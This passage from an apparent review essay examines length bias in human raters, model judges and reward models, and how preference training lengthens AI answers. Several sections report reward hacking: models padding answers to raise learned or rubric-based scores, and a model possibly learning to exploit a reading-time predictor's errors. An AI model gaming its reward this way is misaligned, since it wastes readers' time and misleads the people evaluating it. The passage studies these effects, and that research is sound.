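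Saito and colleagues therefore turned to pairs that people had already judged, from the same Anthropic collection that later supplied PreferRead. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but often disagreed when they had chosen the shorter one. They define verbosity bias as the model's rate of disagreement when people chose the shorter answer minus its rate when people chose the longer one. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, where zero would mean that the model disagreed with people equally often in both cases.

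That measure treats human choices as the truth, which causes two problems. First, the people in this dataset also tended to prefer longer answers, so a model that copied their preference exactly would score zero even if that preference were mistaken. Second, errors in the human labels can produce a positive score for an unbiased model. Suppose that the longer answer really is better in 60% of pairs and that people judge correctly 75% of the time. A model that was always right would then disagree with people in 33% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and 18% of those where they chose the longer one, for a score of 0.15. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 may come from this effect. The result is also three years old, so it is weak evidence of how current models rate answers.

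In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) split the win rate that model raters give an answer into two components. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. In their controlled experiments, length affected the raters' verdicts through information mass. Their proposed benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares a model's answer with a reference answer from the same band of lengths, so that neither wins just by being longer.

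On this account, a model rater that prefers long answers is rewarding what the extra words contain. But information mass measures how much information an answer gives the reader, who may not need all of it. For example, Jupiter's diameter adds information to an answer about which planet is largest, but it doesn't help a reader who only needs the planet's name for a crossword. In the notation of the previous section, information mass increases B′, the benefit as the rater sees it, but subtracts nothing for T, the reader's time.

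### Whether the taste is a mistake

The regressions can't separate the apparent benefit of the extra text from whatever raters deduct for the time it takes to read, because γ combines the two. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may be correlated with real quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning question works through the steps.

There is some evidence that the taste is partly reasonable. In the French data, extra length counted for far more among short answers than among long ones: a standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning in the shorter half and 6.3% in the longer half. One would expect this if people wanted enough information and then cared less about getting more. (It could also be a matter of perception, because an extra paragraph is more noticeable next to a short answer.)

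Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether correcting for style brought their ranking closer to seven independent tests of ability, as it should if style only misled voters. One of the tests was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The correlation with the Epoch index fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 when the correction also included length and language. Correcting for style may therefore remove some real quality along with the bias. However, these tests measure whether a model can solve hard problems, and a model that solves more of them may also write more than its readers need.

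Between the two rounds of voting in RSI Arena, the agents trained their models further on voters' feedback. One model had finished last with a median answer length of 61 tokens. Its median rose to 508, and its deficit against a reference model from Nvidia shrank from 207 rating points to 35, even after correction for style. Its early answers had probably been too short to be useful. Another model's median fell from 519 tokens to 305, yet it stayed level with the reference, and a third gained 98 points while its length hardly changed. Further training altered more than length, so these results can't isolate the effect of length, but voters evidently weren't judging answers by length alone.

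The case that raters favour long answers by mistake rests mainly on how they behave. They skip endings and favour slow replies, and they can see length without reading. Bold text is also easy to see, and its association with winning on the French site fell from 15.8% in single exchanges to 3.1% in longer conversations, where people had presumably engaged more with the answers. If length worked the same way, its association should have fallen too, but the drop from 10.9% to 7.7% could be chance. People also choose whether to continue a conversation, so the single exchanges and longer conversations may differ in other ways.

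Saito and colleagues point out that raters should take verbosity into account, unlike race or gender in studies of fairness. An answer can be too long or too short for its purpose, so a rater who ignored length would be making a mistake. A coefficient of zero is therefore the wrong target.

### Designs that could separate length from content

An experimenter could write three answers to the same question. The brief one gives three facts in 100 words, the padded one gives the same three facts in 300 words, and the full one gives six facts in 300 words. In ordinary voting data, raters mostly compare answers like the brief and full ones, which differ in both length and content. Adding the padded answer lets the experimenter test length against the brief one and content against the full one. If raters choose the padded answer over the brief one, they are rewarding words that take time to read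 and add no facts. If they reject the padded answer but choose the full one, they want the information.

Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test that ran a version of the first comparison on models. Experimenters lengthened lists by repeating items, then asked models whether the result was better. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, judged the longer list better more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. So GPT-4 could mostly reject simple repetition and still favour longer answers when the extra text looked like new material. The length bands in AdapAlpaca resemble the second comparison. They show which answer makes better use of a given length, but not whether the reader would have preferred something half as long.

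LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting with human voters. Zilinskas and colleagues wrote in 2026 that separating bias from quality requires an experiment that varies presentation while the content stays fixed. In such an experiment, padding that the experimenter adds may be clumsier than what an assistant writes, so raters may reject it for its style. Some repetition also helps people understand, so the padding may not all be waste. A separate verbosity rating, like the one in the HelpSteer data, would at least show whether raters had noticed the padding.

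De Langis and colleagues propose asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer, so that they have to finish reading. An experimenter could make the test more informative by asking these questions of half the raters, chosen at random. If these raters didn't prefer the padded answer but the others did, the others were probably rewarding text they hadn't read. If these raters preferred it too, they had read the padding and liked it.

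In all of these designs, the rater chooses before anyone has used the answer. Someone who prefers the longer answer to a question about a tax form hasn't filled in the form yet. The extra facts might prevent an error or distract the person from the deadline, and the preference label would be the same either way.

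## What reward models learn about length, and what training does with it

Raters' slight preference for longer answers can grow at each later step of training. In WebGPT, a collection of human judgments on answers to open-ended questions, raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. The scores from a reward model trained on those judgments had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Training a language model on those scores then lengthened its answers from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues reported these results in 2023, and later audits of reward models build on their work.

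They repeated the exercise on two other datasets, using Llama-7B, a Meta model from that year, throughout. Stack consists of pairs of answers from technical question sites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. For RLCD, a language model wrote two answers to each request, one of them after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The other answer counts as preferred, with no human raters involved.

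| Dataset | How often the longer answer was preferred | Correlation of score with length | Tokens per answer, before and after training | Share of the gain in score left at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

In RLCD, the bias towards length came from the way a program built the preference pairs, so a reward model can favour longer responses even if no person did.

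A 55.7% win rate can lead to a correlation of 0.72 because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how much one changes with the other. If a reward model learned only that longer answers win slightly more often, and so added a tiny amount to the score for every word, the correlation between length and score would be 1, however tiny the amount, because length would account for every difference between scores. A high correlation can therefore mean that the reward model learned little besides length. The language model can then keep raising its score by writing more.

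The WebGPT reward model had learned little beyond a preference for longer answers. It predicted the raters' choices 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues also found that the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores stayed near zero for most pairs during training. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher although the label favoured the shorter one. If raters chose those shorter answers partly because they were quicker to read, the scores didn't reflect that. Reward models with nearly twice as many parameters were only slightly more accurate.

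### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the rise in score came from length. They sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide, compared the average scores within each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. They call the result non-length reward gain. On WebGPT, training raised the average score by 0.82, but the non-length reward gain was only 0.02.

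That 2% is a shaky estimate, because few WebGPT answers from before training were as long as those from after it. A second run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the answers to about 120 tokens, and the share in that run was 15%. The share on Stack was high because its answers were already close to the length limit when training began, so there was little left to gain by writing more.

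The measure also attributes to length any other changes that occurred as answers got longer. In the magnet example, training turned a short wrong answer into a long correct one, and a comparison within bands could attribute that whole improvement to length. So the WebGPT figure doesn't mean that 98% of the gain was padding.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that ignores what an answer says:

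R*(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

L is a target length, which they set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. They trained a language model on this reward, keeping the penalty for drift, and compared its answers with those of the starting model.

On WebGPT, the model trained on the token count won 56% of the comparisons, and the model trained on the learned reward won 58%. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack. By this test, a reward model trained on thousands of preferences was hardly more useful than a token count.

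The judges in this test were twelve simulated raters built from OpenAI's models, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge may favour length. But the raters didn't judge by length alone. When the starting model wrote eight answers to each WebGPT question and submitted the longest, averaging 141 tokens, it won only 48% of the time. The model trained on the token count did better with answers averaging 118 tokens. Without the drift penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive text, so the model has to write something descriptive to reach the target length. No person read the answers, so the experiment can't establish what a person would have gained from them.

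### Attempts to remove the lean

The most direct repair was to balance the data. For each difference in length between two answers, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred exactly as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT this moved the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of that loss was to be expected, because balancing leaves fewer pairs to learn from. Also, if the test pairs still reflected the raters' preference for longer answers, a reward model that ignored length could no longer use that preference to predict their choices.

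Balancing worked much better on Stack. The correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, so the reward model still gave a useful training signal. After training, the language model wrote 148 tokens per answer, down from 203 before, and the simulated judges preferred these answers to the usual 257-token ones 57% of the time. On RLCD, however, balancing hardly changed the correlation, which fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

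Another repair added pairs in which an answer to the right question beats an answer to some other question. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. Yet on RLCD the trained model's answers grew from 94 tokens to 112, so a lower correlation in the reward model doesn't guarantee shorter answers from the language model. A third attempt kept only the pairs that an earlier reward model had predicted with low confidence, which reduced accuracy on every dataset.

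Singhal and colleagues also tried changing the last step of training without changing the reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length, discarded answers over a limit, tripled the drift penalty, or rescaled the scores. With the length penalty, training failed to converge on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers won only 44% of comparisons with answers from the usual training. Whenever one of these changes worked, the model still wrote longer answers than it had before this step.

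In one of these runs, on WebGPT, rescaling the scores shortened the answers from 230 tokens to 128. The simulated judges still chose the shorter answers 49% of the time, even though they may favour length. The 102 tokens removed amount to roughly 75 words, or 19 seconds of reading at 240 words a minute. This result doesn't show whether human readers would have missed the extra text, since a detail that rarely affects a verdict could still help someone who needs it.

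Direct preference optimization also lengthened answers, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. But the effect on length depends on what the labels reward. Refusals are short and usually harmless, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's judgments of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Training on those scores didn't lengthen answers.

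Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) independently found the same preference for longer answers in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness, then used it to score 4,000 answers. Longer answers tended to get higher scores, even though some of the judgments concerned harmlessness. But they plotted all 4,000 answers together, so the pattern may not hold among answers to the same question.

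### Recent reward models

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a trivia question, giving 2 to a 5-word answer and 1 to a 10-word answer. It also scores two answers to a tax question, giving 5 to a 200-word answer and 4 to a 300-word answer. Longer answers tend to score higher across all four, but the shorter answer to each question scores higher. Training depends on the comparison within each question, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change what the language model learns to write.

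Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured both kinds of correlation in five reward models. Four were recent models near the top of a public ranking, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, from 2023, was built on a small language model, DeBERTa. The same-prompt figures come from sets of 64 answers to each prompt, first for general requests and then for school mathematics.

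| Reward model | All prompts together | Same prompt, general requests | Same prompt, mathematics | Chose a concise correct answer over a wrong one | Chose a verbose correct answer over a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
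| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

All five models' scores still rise with length when answers to different prompts are pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, the recent models' correlations are small for general requests and close to zero for mathematics. Singhal and colleagues found a much higher same-prompt correlation, 0.72, but the difference isn't a clean measure of progress because the two studies used answers from different models to different questions. Even the old DeBERTa model's correlation was only 0.168 on the general requests.

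A correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt can also mislead. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested six language models as graders, each using a written list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a typical correlation between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet some of the answer sheets came from a model that wrote about 230 characters per answer and others from one that wrote about 520, and their average scores were 0.875 and 0.868. Answers that met more criteria tended to be longer, but the model that wrote more didn't score higher overall. These graders weren't reward models fitted to preferences, but a length correlation can mislead in the same way for reward models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing the correlation, also acknowledges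 that the right correlation may not be zero.

### When the bias turns against long answers

The last two columns of the table come from a controlled test that avoids much of this problem. Fein and colleagues collected correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, then had a language model rewrite each correct solution at greater length with the same final answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose ones 477. If wordiness did not affect a reward model's scores, it would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was concise or verbose.

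The DeBERTa model chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was verbose, but did no better than chance when it was concise, so it was mostly picking the longer text. All four recent models, by contrast, were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose, by 25 percentage points for the Allen Institute's model and by 7.5 to 14 points for the Skywork models.

Fein and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' developers, who curated the training data to remove the preference for length. This explanation is plausible, but Fein and colleagues didn't compare versions of one model with and without the curation. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes or clumsy phrasing that deserved a lower score.

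A deduction for 306 unnecessary words can be reasonable, since they take about 77 seconds to read and someone choosing between two correct solutions might well want the shorter one. But here the deduction sometimes outweighed the penalty for a wrong answer, and few readers would accept a wrong answer to save a minute. In the notation of the earlier sections, k is now above zero, but only as a side effect of cleaning the data, and it has no particular connection to w, the value of a reader's time.

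Some newer test sets check for bias toward shorter answers as well as longer ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter answers regardless of quality, and distinguishes it from a preference for needless detail and repetition. One of its tests uses 1,000 real pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which the voter rejected the answer favored on style.

Favouring short answers could have side effects, because brevity is correlated with other qualities. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a quarrel online. Other users had judged these people to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A reward for brevity might therefore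 also encourage models to take the user's side, though this comparison doesn't show that it does.

Fein and colleagues also found that putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers reduced how often the five reward models chose the correct answer over a wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average. Training on these scores would tend to remove such phrases, even though they take about a second to read and, when the doubt is justified, help readers decide what to check.

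### What training does with newer rewards

Penalizing length in a reward can also lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on scores from the Skywork-Llama model in the table, and its answers averaged 204 tokens. When they added a penalty for each token, the average fell to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had not changed that accuracy, so the penalty evidently caused the drop.

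Some developers now replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a grading model checks one by one. Many criteria require an answer to include something, such as a warning or a cause, while others require it to avoid something. Adding text can help an answer meet the first kind of criterion but can never make it fail one, so a rubric made up entirely of that kind doesn't penalize an answer for taking more of the reader's time.

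*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that answers nearly tripled in length over training, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. At six characters to a word, including the space, the increase adds about two and a half minutes of reading. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, answers grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444. An answer's length was strongly correlated with the number of "includes" criteria it met, but not with the number of "avoids" criteria. The study doesn't claim that the "includes" criteria caused the growth.

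Training on rubrics can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), which also concerns medical questions, the original model averaged 683 tokens per answer. Training on human-written rubrics cut this to 425, and training on the paper's reusable rubrics cut it to 364. The paper cautions that shorter answers can still exploit weaknesses in the grading.

The longer answers in the first of these rubric studies also contained more factual claims. Each additional claim could be wrong, so a patient would have more to check as well as more to read. Neither study measured how long this checking takes or how many of the errors a patient would find.

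## How reading time, checking effort and mental load are measured

The simplest way to estimate how long an answer takes to read is to divide its word count by a reading rate. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) gives average times per word from two eye-tracking studies of native speakers reading English prose. Readers spent 193 milliseconds per word (311 words a minute) on *Guardian* articles in OneStop, and 200 milliseconds per word (300 words a minute) on passages of about 50 words in Provo.

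Those rates are slightly too fast because they include the time the eye rests on a word but not its jumps between words. A rate of 240 words a minute, or 250 milliseconds a word, allows some time for the jumps and for pauses to think.

People who are searching for something get through text much faster. *Time-Based Calibration of Effectiveness Measures* (Smucker and Clarke, 2012) used a study of search users to estimate how long people spend on a document. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) reports the estimate as 0.018 seconds per word plus a fixed 7.8 seconds. By that formula, a 120-word document takes 10 seconds and a 400-word document takes 15. The extra 280 words add 5 seconds, compared with 70 seconds at 240 words a minute.

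This difference can change whether extra words are worth reading, even when the word count stays the same. In the earlier example, the 280 extra words were worth 40 cents, but reading them in full cost 58 cents for a reader whose time is worth $30 an hour. Skimming them would cost only about 4 cents, so a skimmer would benefit overall, provided they still noticed whatever makes the words valuable.

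### Watching people read

An eye tracker uses a camera to record where a person is looking. Moments when the gaze stays roughly still are called fixations, and researchers add them up for each word to see which words the person skipped, reread or lingered over. The recordings don't show why, since a long look at a sentence might mean that the reader is confused, doubts the claim or finds it interesting. Eye tracking also needs equipment and volunteers, which limits how much text researchers can test. Mouse tracking, the method behind PreferRead, is slower but needs only an ordinary web page.

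Websites can record time without special equipment. Search companies log dwell time, which is how long someone spends on a page after clicking on it in the results. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* describes time as the most common stand-in for effort, which is hard to define or measure directly. But a log can't show whether the person was reading or had left the page open while doing something else. A short visit might mean that the page answered the question at once or that the person gave up. In a chat, the time between an answer and the next message also includes the time spent writing that message.

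Timing the whole task avoids some of these problems. Suppose a programmer finishes a repair in 20 minutes with a short answer and in 15 minutes with a long one. The long answer may have taken two extra minutes to read and saved seven minutes of debugging. Measuring only reading time would count the two extra minutes and miss the seven saved. However, task time doesn't show which part of the answer helped, and it varies so much between people that an experimenter needs many participants to detect a small difference.

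### Predicting reading time

Cekini and colleagues trained a model, RoBERTa-RT, to predict reading times so they could compare many texts without running an eye-tracking study on each one. They fitted RoBERTa, a small language model, to the average time readers had spent on each of about 79,000 words from newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedia entries. On texts it hadn't seen in training, its estimates of the average time per word were off by 15 milliseconds for OneStop and 16 for Provo, or about 8%.

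They then gave 500 news articles to GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, and asked it to rewrite each one in its own words without adding or omitting facts. It refused four requests, which left 496 pairs of articles and rewrites.

| Average per article | Human original | Model's rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 511.2 | 496.4 | −2.7% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
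| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |

The rewrites were shorter, but they saved only about a second and a half per article, less than the reduction in word count would suggest. The change in total time had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across articles, so if the changes followed a bell curve, nearly four in ten rewrites would take longer to read than the original.

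The rewrites used longer words (5.25 characters on average, up from 4.95) and rarer words, and repeated words less often. Readers generally take longer to read long and rare words. But the words were also easier to predict from the ones before them, which generally speeds up reading. Cekini and colleagues measured this predictability with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a word in its context. Average surprisal fell by 6.5%, but predicted reading time per word still rose.

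The articles that lost more words tended to show a larger rise in predicted time per word. The rank correlation between the change in word count and the change in time per word was −0.46. Cekini and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off: shorter text requires more processing per word.

Arithmetic could explain part of that pattern. If a sentence has ten short words that take 150 milliseconds each to read and ten long words that take 300, the average is 225 milliseconds per word. Deleting two of the short words raises the average to 233, although each remaining word takes as long as before. The sentence now has 10% fewer words and takes 6.7% less time to read. A higher time per word therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reader works harder. Total reading time is a better guide to the burden on the reader, and in this study the predicted total fell.

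All of these times are predictions by RoBERTa-RT, and nobody timed people reading the 496 pairs. The model's typical error of 15 or 16 milliseconds per word is more than four times the 3.5-millisecond difference between originals and rewrites. Random errors would largely cancel out over so many pairs, but a consistent error would remain. RoBERTa-RT learned from people reading human prose, so it may slightly but consistently misjudge how they read a language model's vocabulary. The differences were statistically significant, but significance tests can't detect a consistent error. Cekini and colleagues say studies with human participants are needed to confirm the effect.

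The rewriting instructions also kept the facts the same, so the results cover only differences in wording. Many of the longer answers people complain about also contain additional material.

### Measuring mental load and checking

Two people can spend a minute reading the same answer, and one can find it much harder than the other. NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s, asks people to rate a task they have just finished. The six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the simplest version, the score is the average of the six ratings. Someone who gives 70, 5, 40, 30, 60 and 35 out of 100 gets a load score of 40.

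The questionnaire is quick and can reveal strain that timing misses. But people rate the whole task from memory, so the score doesn't show which paragraph caused the strain. A score of 40 might reflect a hard subject or a badly written answer, and an experimenter can tell these apart only by comparing different answers to the same question. A fluent answer may also feel easy because the reader hasn't noticed that it is wrong.

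Secondary-task tests rely less on people's opinions. Participants read while doing something simple, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If they respond in 400 milliseconds while reading one answer and 480 while reading another, the second answer is probably taking more of their attention. The test can't distinguish attention spent on a useful idea from attention spent finding that idea among irrelevant ones. It also interrupts the reading, and some people may read less carefully so they can respond faster.

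Comprehension questions can catch that. OneStop asked one after every paragraph, which gave readers a reason to pay attention and may have made them read more carefully than usual. But the experimenter chooses the questions, which may concern details the reader never needed. A better test of reader cost is whether people can do what they asked for help with.

Checking effort is harder to measure than reading time because people can skip checking. If someone spends ten seconds checking an answer, the claims may have been easy to verify, or the person may have taken them on trust. Experiments on checking therefore need to record both the time people spend and the mistakes they miss. One approach is to plant a known error in each answer. For example, readers of one answer might check for 40 seconds and 80% find the error, while readers of another check for 20 seconds and 30% find it. The second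 group spends less time checking, but more of them could go on to act on the error.

### Measuring surplus text

The instruments so far measure what a text demands of its reader, but not how much of it the reader could have done without. YapBench, the test that Borisov and colleagues built from minimal sufficient answers, measures this directly:

surplus = max(0, L − B)

An answer's surplus length is L − B, where L is the length of the model's answer in characters and B is the length of the shortest sufficient answer. For example, the prompt "Count lines in file.txt" needs only a 14-character command. If a model adds two sentences explaining the command and its output, bringing the whole answer to 173 characters, the surplus is 159 characters.

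The results show that a model can be brief with one kind of request and wordy with another. These are the median surpluses, in characters, for four of the models.

| Model | Vague or empty inputs | Factual questions | One-line code | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

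GPT-5 and Grok-4.1-fast have nearly the same average, but GPT-5 is brief on factual questions, while Grok-4.1-fast is brief on vague inputs. One vague input was just the number 42, and Gemini-3-Flash replied with information about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the character code for an asterisk.

At six characters per word and 240 words a minute, a reader needs about a minute for the surplus text from GLM-4.5, the wordiest of the 76 models, and about four seconds for GPT-5's. A model in the middle of the ranking wrote roughly 274 surplus characters, which take about 11 seconds to read. That is little time for one answer, but it adds up for someone who asks dozens of questions a day.

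The shortest sufficient answer is partly a matter of judgment. In one of Borisov and colleagues' examples, the minimal answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", so the "°C" in "0°C" counts as surplus. Elsewhere they list "0°C" as the minimal answer to almost the same question. The formula also doesn't penalize answers that are too short, and the benchmark doesn't check whether answers are correct. Skipping that check is reasonable when nearly every model knows the facts, but a model trained only to reduce the surplus could get a perfect score by writing nothing.

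Some surplus text may be a sign that the model is uncertain of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), in *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, call this verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when unsure. They asked 14 models questions with short correct answers, such as a name or a number, and told them to be as concise as possible. GPT-3.5-Turbo then compared each response with the correct answer and marked it verbose if it contained redundant words. Its labels matched a human's on 93 of 100 samples.

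By this measure, 29% of GPT-4o's responses were verbose, as were 54% of those from Mistral-7B, a small model. The padding included repeated questions, unnecessary details and vague replies. One model, when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, answered, "It is very large". Another, when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, although the correct answer was bunny costumes.

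Verbose responses were also less accurate. On average, their share of the correct answer's words was 8.6 percentage points lower than that of concise responses. Extra words can't lower this score, so a penalty for length doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose as responses got longer. For the three open models, they used perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a low probability to the words it writes.

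This doesn't establish that padding causes mistakes, because a hard question could make a model both wordier and less accurate. GPT-3.5-Turbo could also see the correct answer when it judged verbosity, so it may have marked some responses as verbose partly because they were wrong. The models tested were from around 2024 and answered short questions, and newer models may behave differently with longer ones. If the link between padding and mistakes does hold more widely, removing the padding could save reading time but also remove a hint that the answer should be checked.

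When a model gave a verbose response, the researchers sent the question to a stronger model. With Mistral-7B followed by GPT-4o, 16% of the final responses were verbose, fewer than for either model alone. But as they describe it, the verbosity check uses the correct answer, which an assistant wouldn't have in ordinary use.

### Counting the time to reach a useful fact

A surplus word costs more before the fact a reader wants than after it, because many readers stop once they have found the fact. Smucker and Clarke developed time-biased gain to take account of this in search results. It gives less credit to useful material that takes longer to reach. Tan and Clarke (2014), in *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference*, give its general form:

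TBG = ∫₀^∞ (dG/dt) · D(t) dt

G(t) is the total benefit a reader would have gained by time t, so dG/dt is the rate at which benefit arrives. D(t) is the probability that the reader is still reading at time t. If an answer contains a single useful fact worth 1, the integral of D(t) × dG/dt equals D(t) when the reader reaches that fact. D usually falls exponentially, as D(t) = 2^(−t/h), where h is the time by which half of readers have stopped.

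Suppose h is 60 seconds, and a 120-word answer and a 400-word answer contain the same fact. "Near the start" here means after 20 words.

| Answer | Time to reach the fact | Time-biased gain | Time to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 words, fact near the start | 5 s | 0.94 | 30 s |
| 120 words, fact at the end | 30 s | 0.71 | 30 s |
| 400 words, fact near the start | 5 s | 0.94 | 100 s |
| 400 words, fact at the end | 100 s | 0.31 | 100 s |

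When the fact comes at the end, the longer answer scores less than half as much as the shorter one. When the fact comes near the start, the two score the same, and the long answer scores higher than a short one that puts the fact last. Borisov and colleagues reproduce a reply in which DeepSeek-v3.2, asked who discovered penicillin, named Alexander Fleming within its first twenty words, then continued for several hundred more. YapBench would count nearly all of that text as surplus, while time-biased gain would deduct almost nothing for it.

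Which measure better reflects the time a reader spends depends on whether the reader stops after finding the answer. Someone who needs a name for a quiz can stop at "Fleming". Someone who isn't sure whether an important qualification follows may read the rest, and time-biased gain doesn't count that extra time. It also gives full credit for a fact that a patient reader reaches after 100 seconds, because the score falls only to account for readers who leave before reaching it. In terms of the net-value formula, time-biased gain reduces the expected benefit B but never subtracts w·T.

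That omission matters less in search, where people often want several documents. Time spent on one document delays the next, so even padding at the end of a document lowers the score. Clarke (2013) notes in *Time-Biased Gain* that the measure can also account for near-duplicates. In a chat answer, a closing summary that repeats an earlier point would likewise add no benefit and delay whatever came next.

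The result depends heavily on h. If half of readers are still reading after ten minutes, the two answers that end with the fact score 0.97 and 0.89, so the extra 280 words lower the score by only 0.08. Logs of when people stop reading could help estimate h, although they would include both people who had found what they wanted and people who had given up, with no way to tell them apart.

Tan and Clarke also describe a simpler alternative, the U-measure, which discounts each useful character according to its position in the text. In their test, a character's value fell to zero at 12,000 characters, so a character at position 120 kept 99% of its value and one at position 2,400 kept 80%. The U-measure requires no estimate of reading speed, but it counts a dense passage and an easy one as equal effort if they have the same number of characters.

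### Which measures training could use

Preference training scores many answers without asking a person about each one, so measures of reading time, checking effort and mental load have to use either the text alone or information prepared in advance for each prompt.

Word counts meet that requirement easily. A predictor such as RoBERTa-RT would too, because it is small enough to run during training. But in the news rewrites, its estimate of the time saved differed from the reduction in words by only 1.5 percentage points, so it would often add little to a word count. It could be more useful for comparing two answers of similar length when one is much denser. A language model might also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor underestimated how long people spend on strings of abbreviations, the model could learn to write more of them, which would lower the predicted time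 even though people took longer to read the answers.

Surplus length and time-biased gain need more preparation. For a factual question, a developer could write the shortest sufficient answer once, then have a program find where the fact appears in each new response. The developer would also need to check correctness separately so that an empty answer didn't score best. For advice on sleeping better, the useful facts differ between readers, so there may be no single shortest answer or agreed list of facts to look for.

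Checking effort and mental load aren't ready for this use. A developer could follow Cekini and colleagues by timing people as they check thousands of claims, then training a model to predict the times. But a pharmacist might verify a dosage in seconds when a patient would need ten minutes, so the prediction would have to depend on the reader. Counting factual claims would be easier, but it would give a dosage the same weight as the diameter of Jupiter.

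## Experiments on how people read and check AI answers

People trust an AI answer more when its explanation is longer, even if the explanation doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by varying the length of explanations. They showed people a question with a language model's answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, a Google model from 2023, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Between 50% and 63% of the answers were correct, depending on the model.

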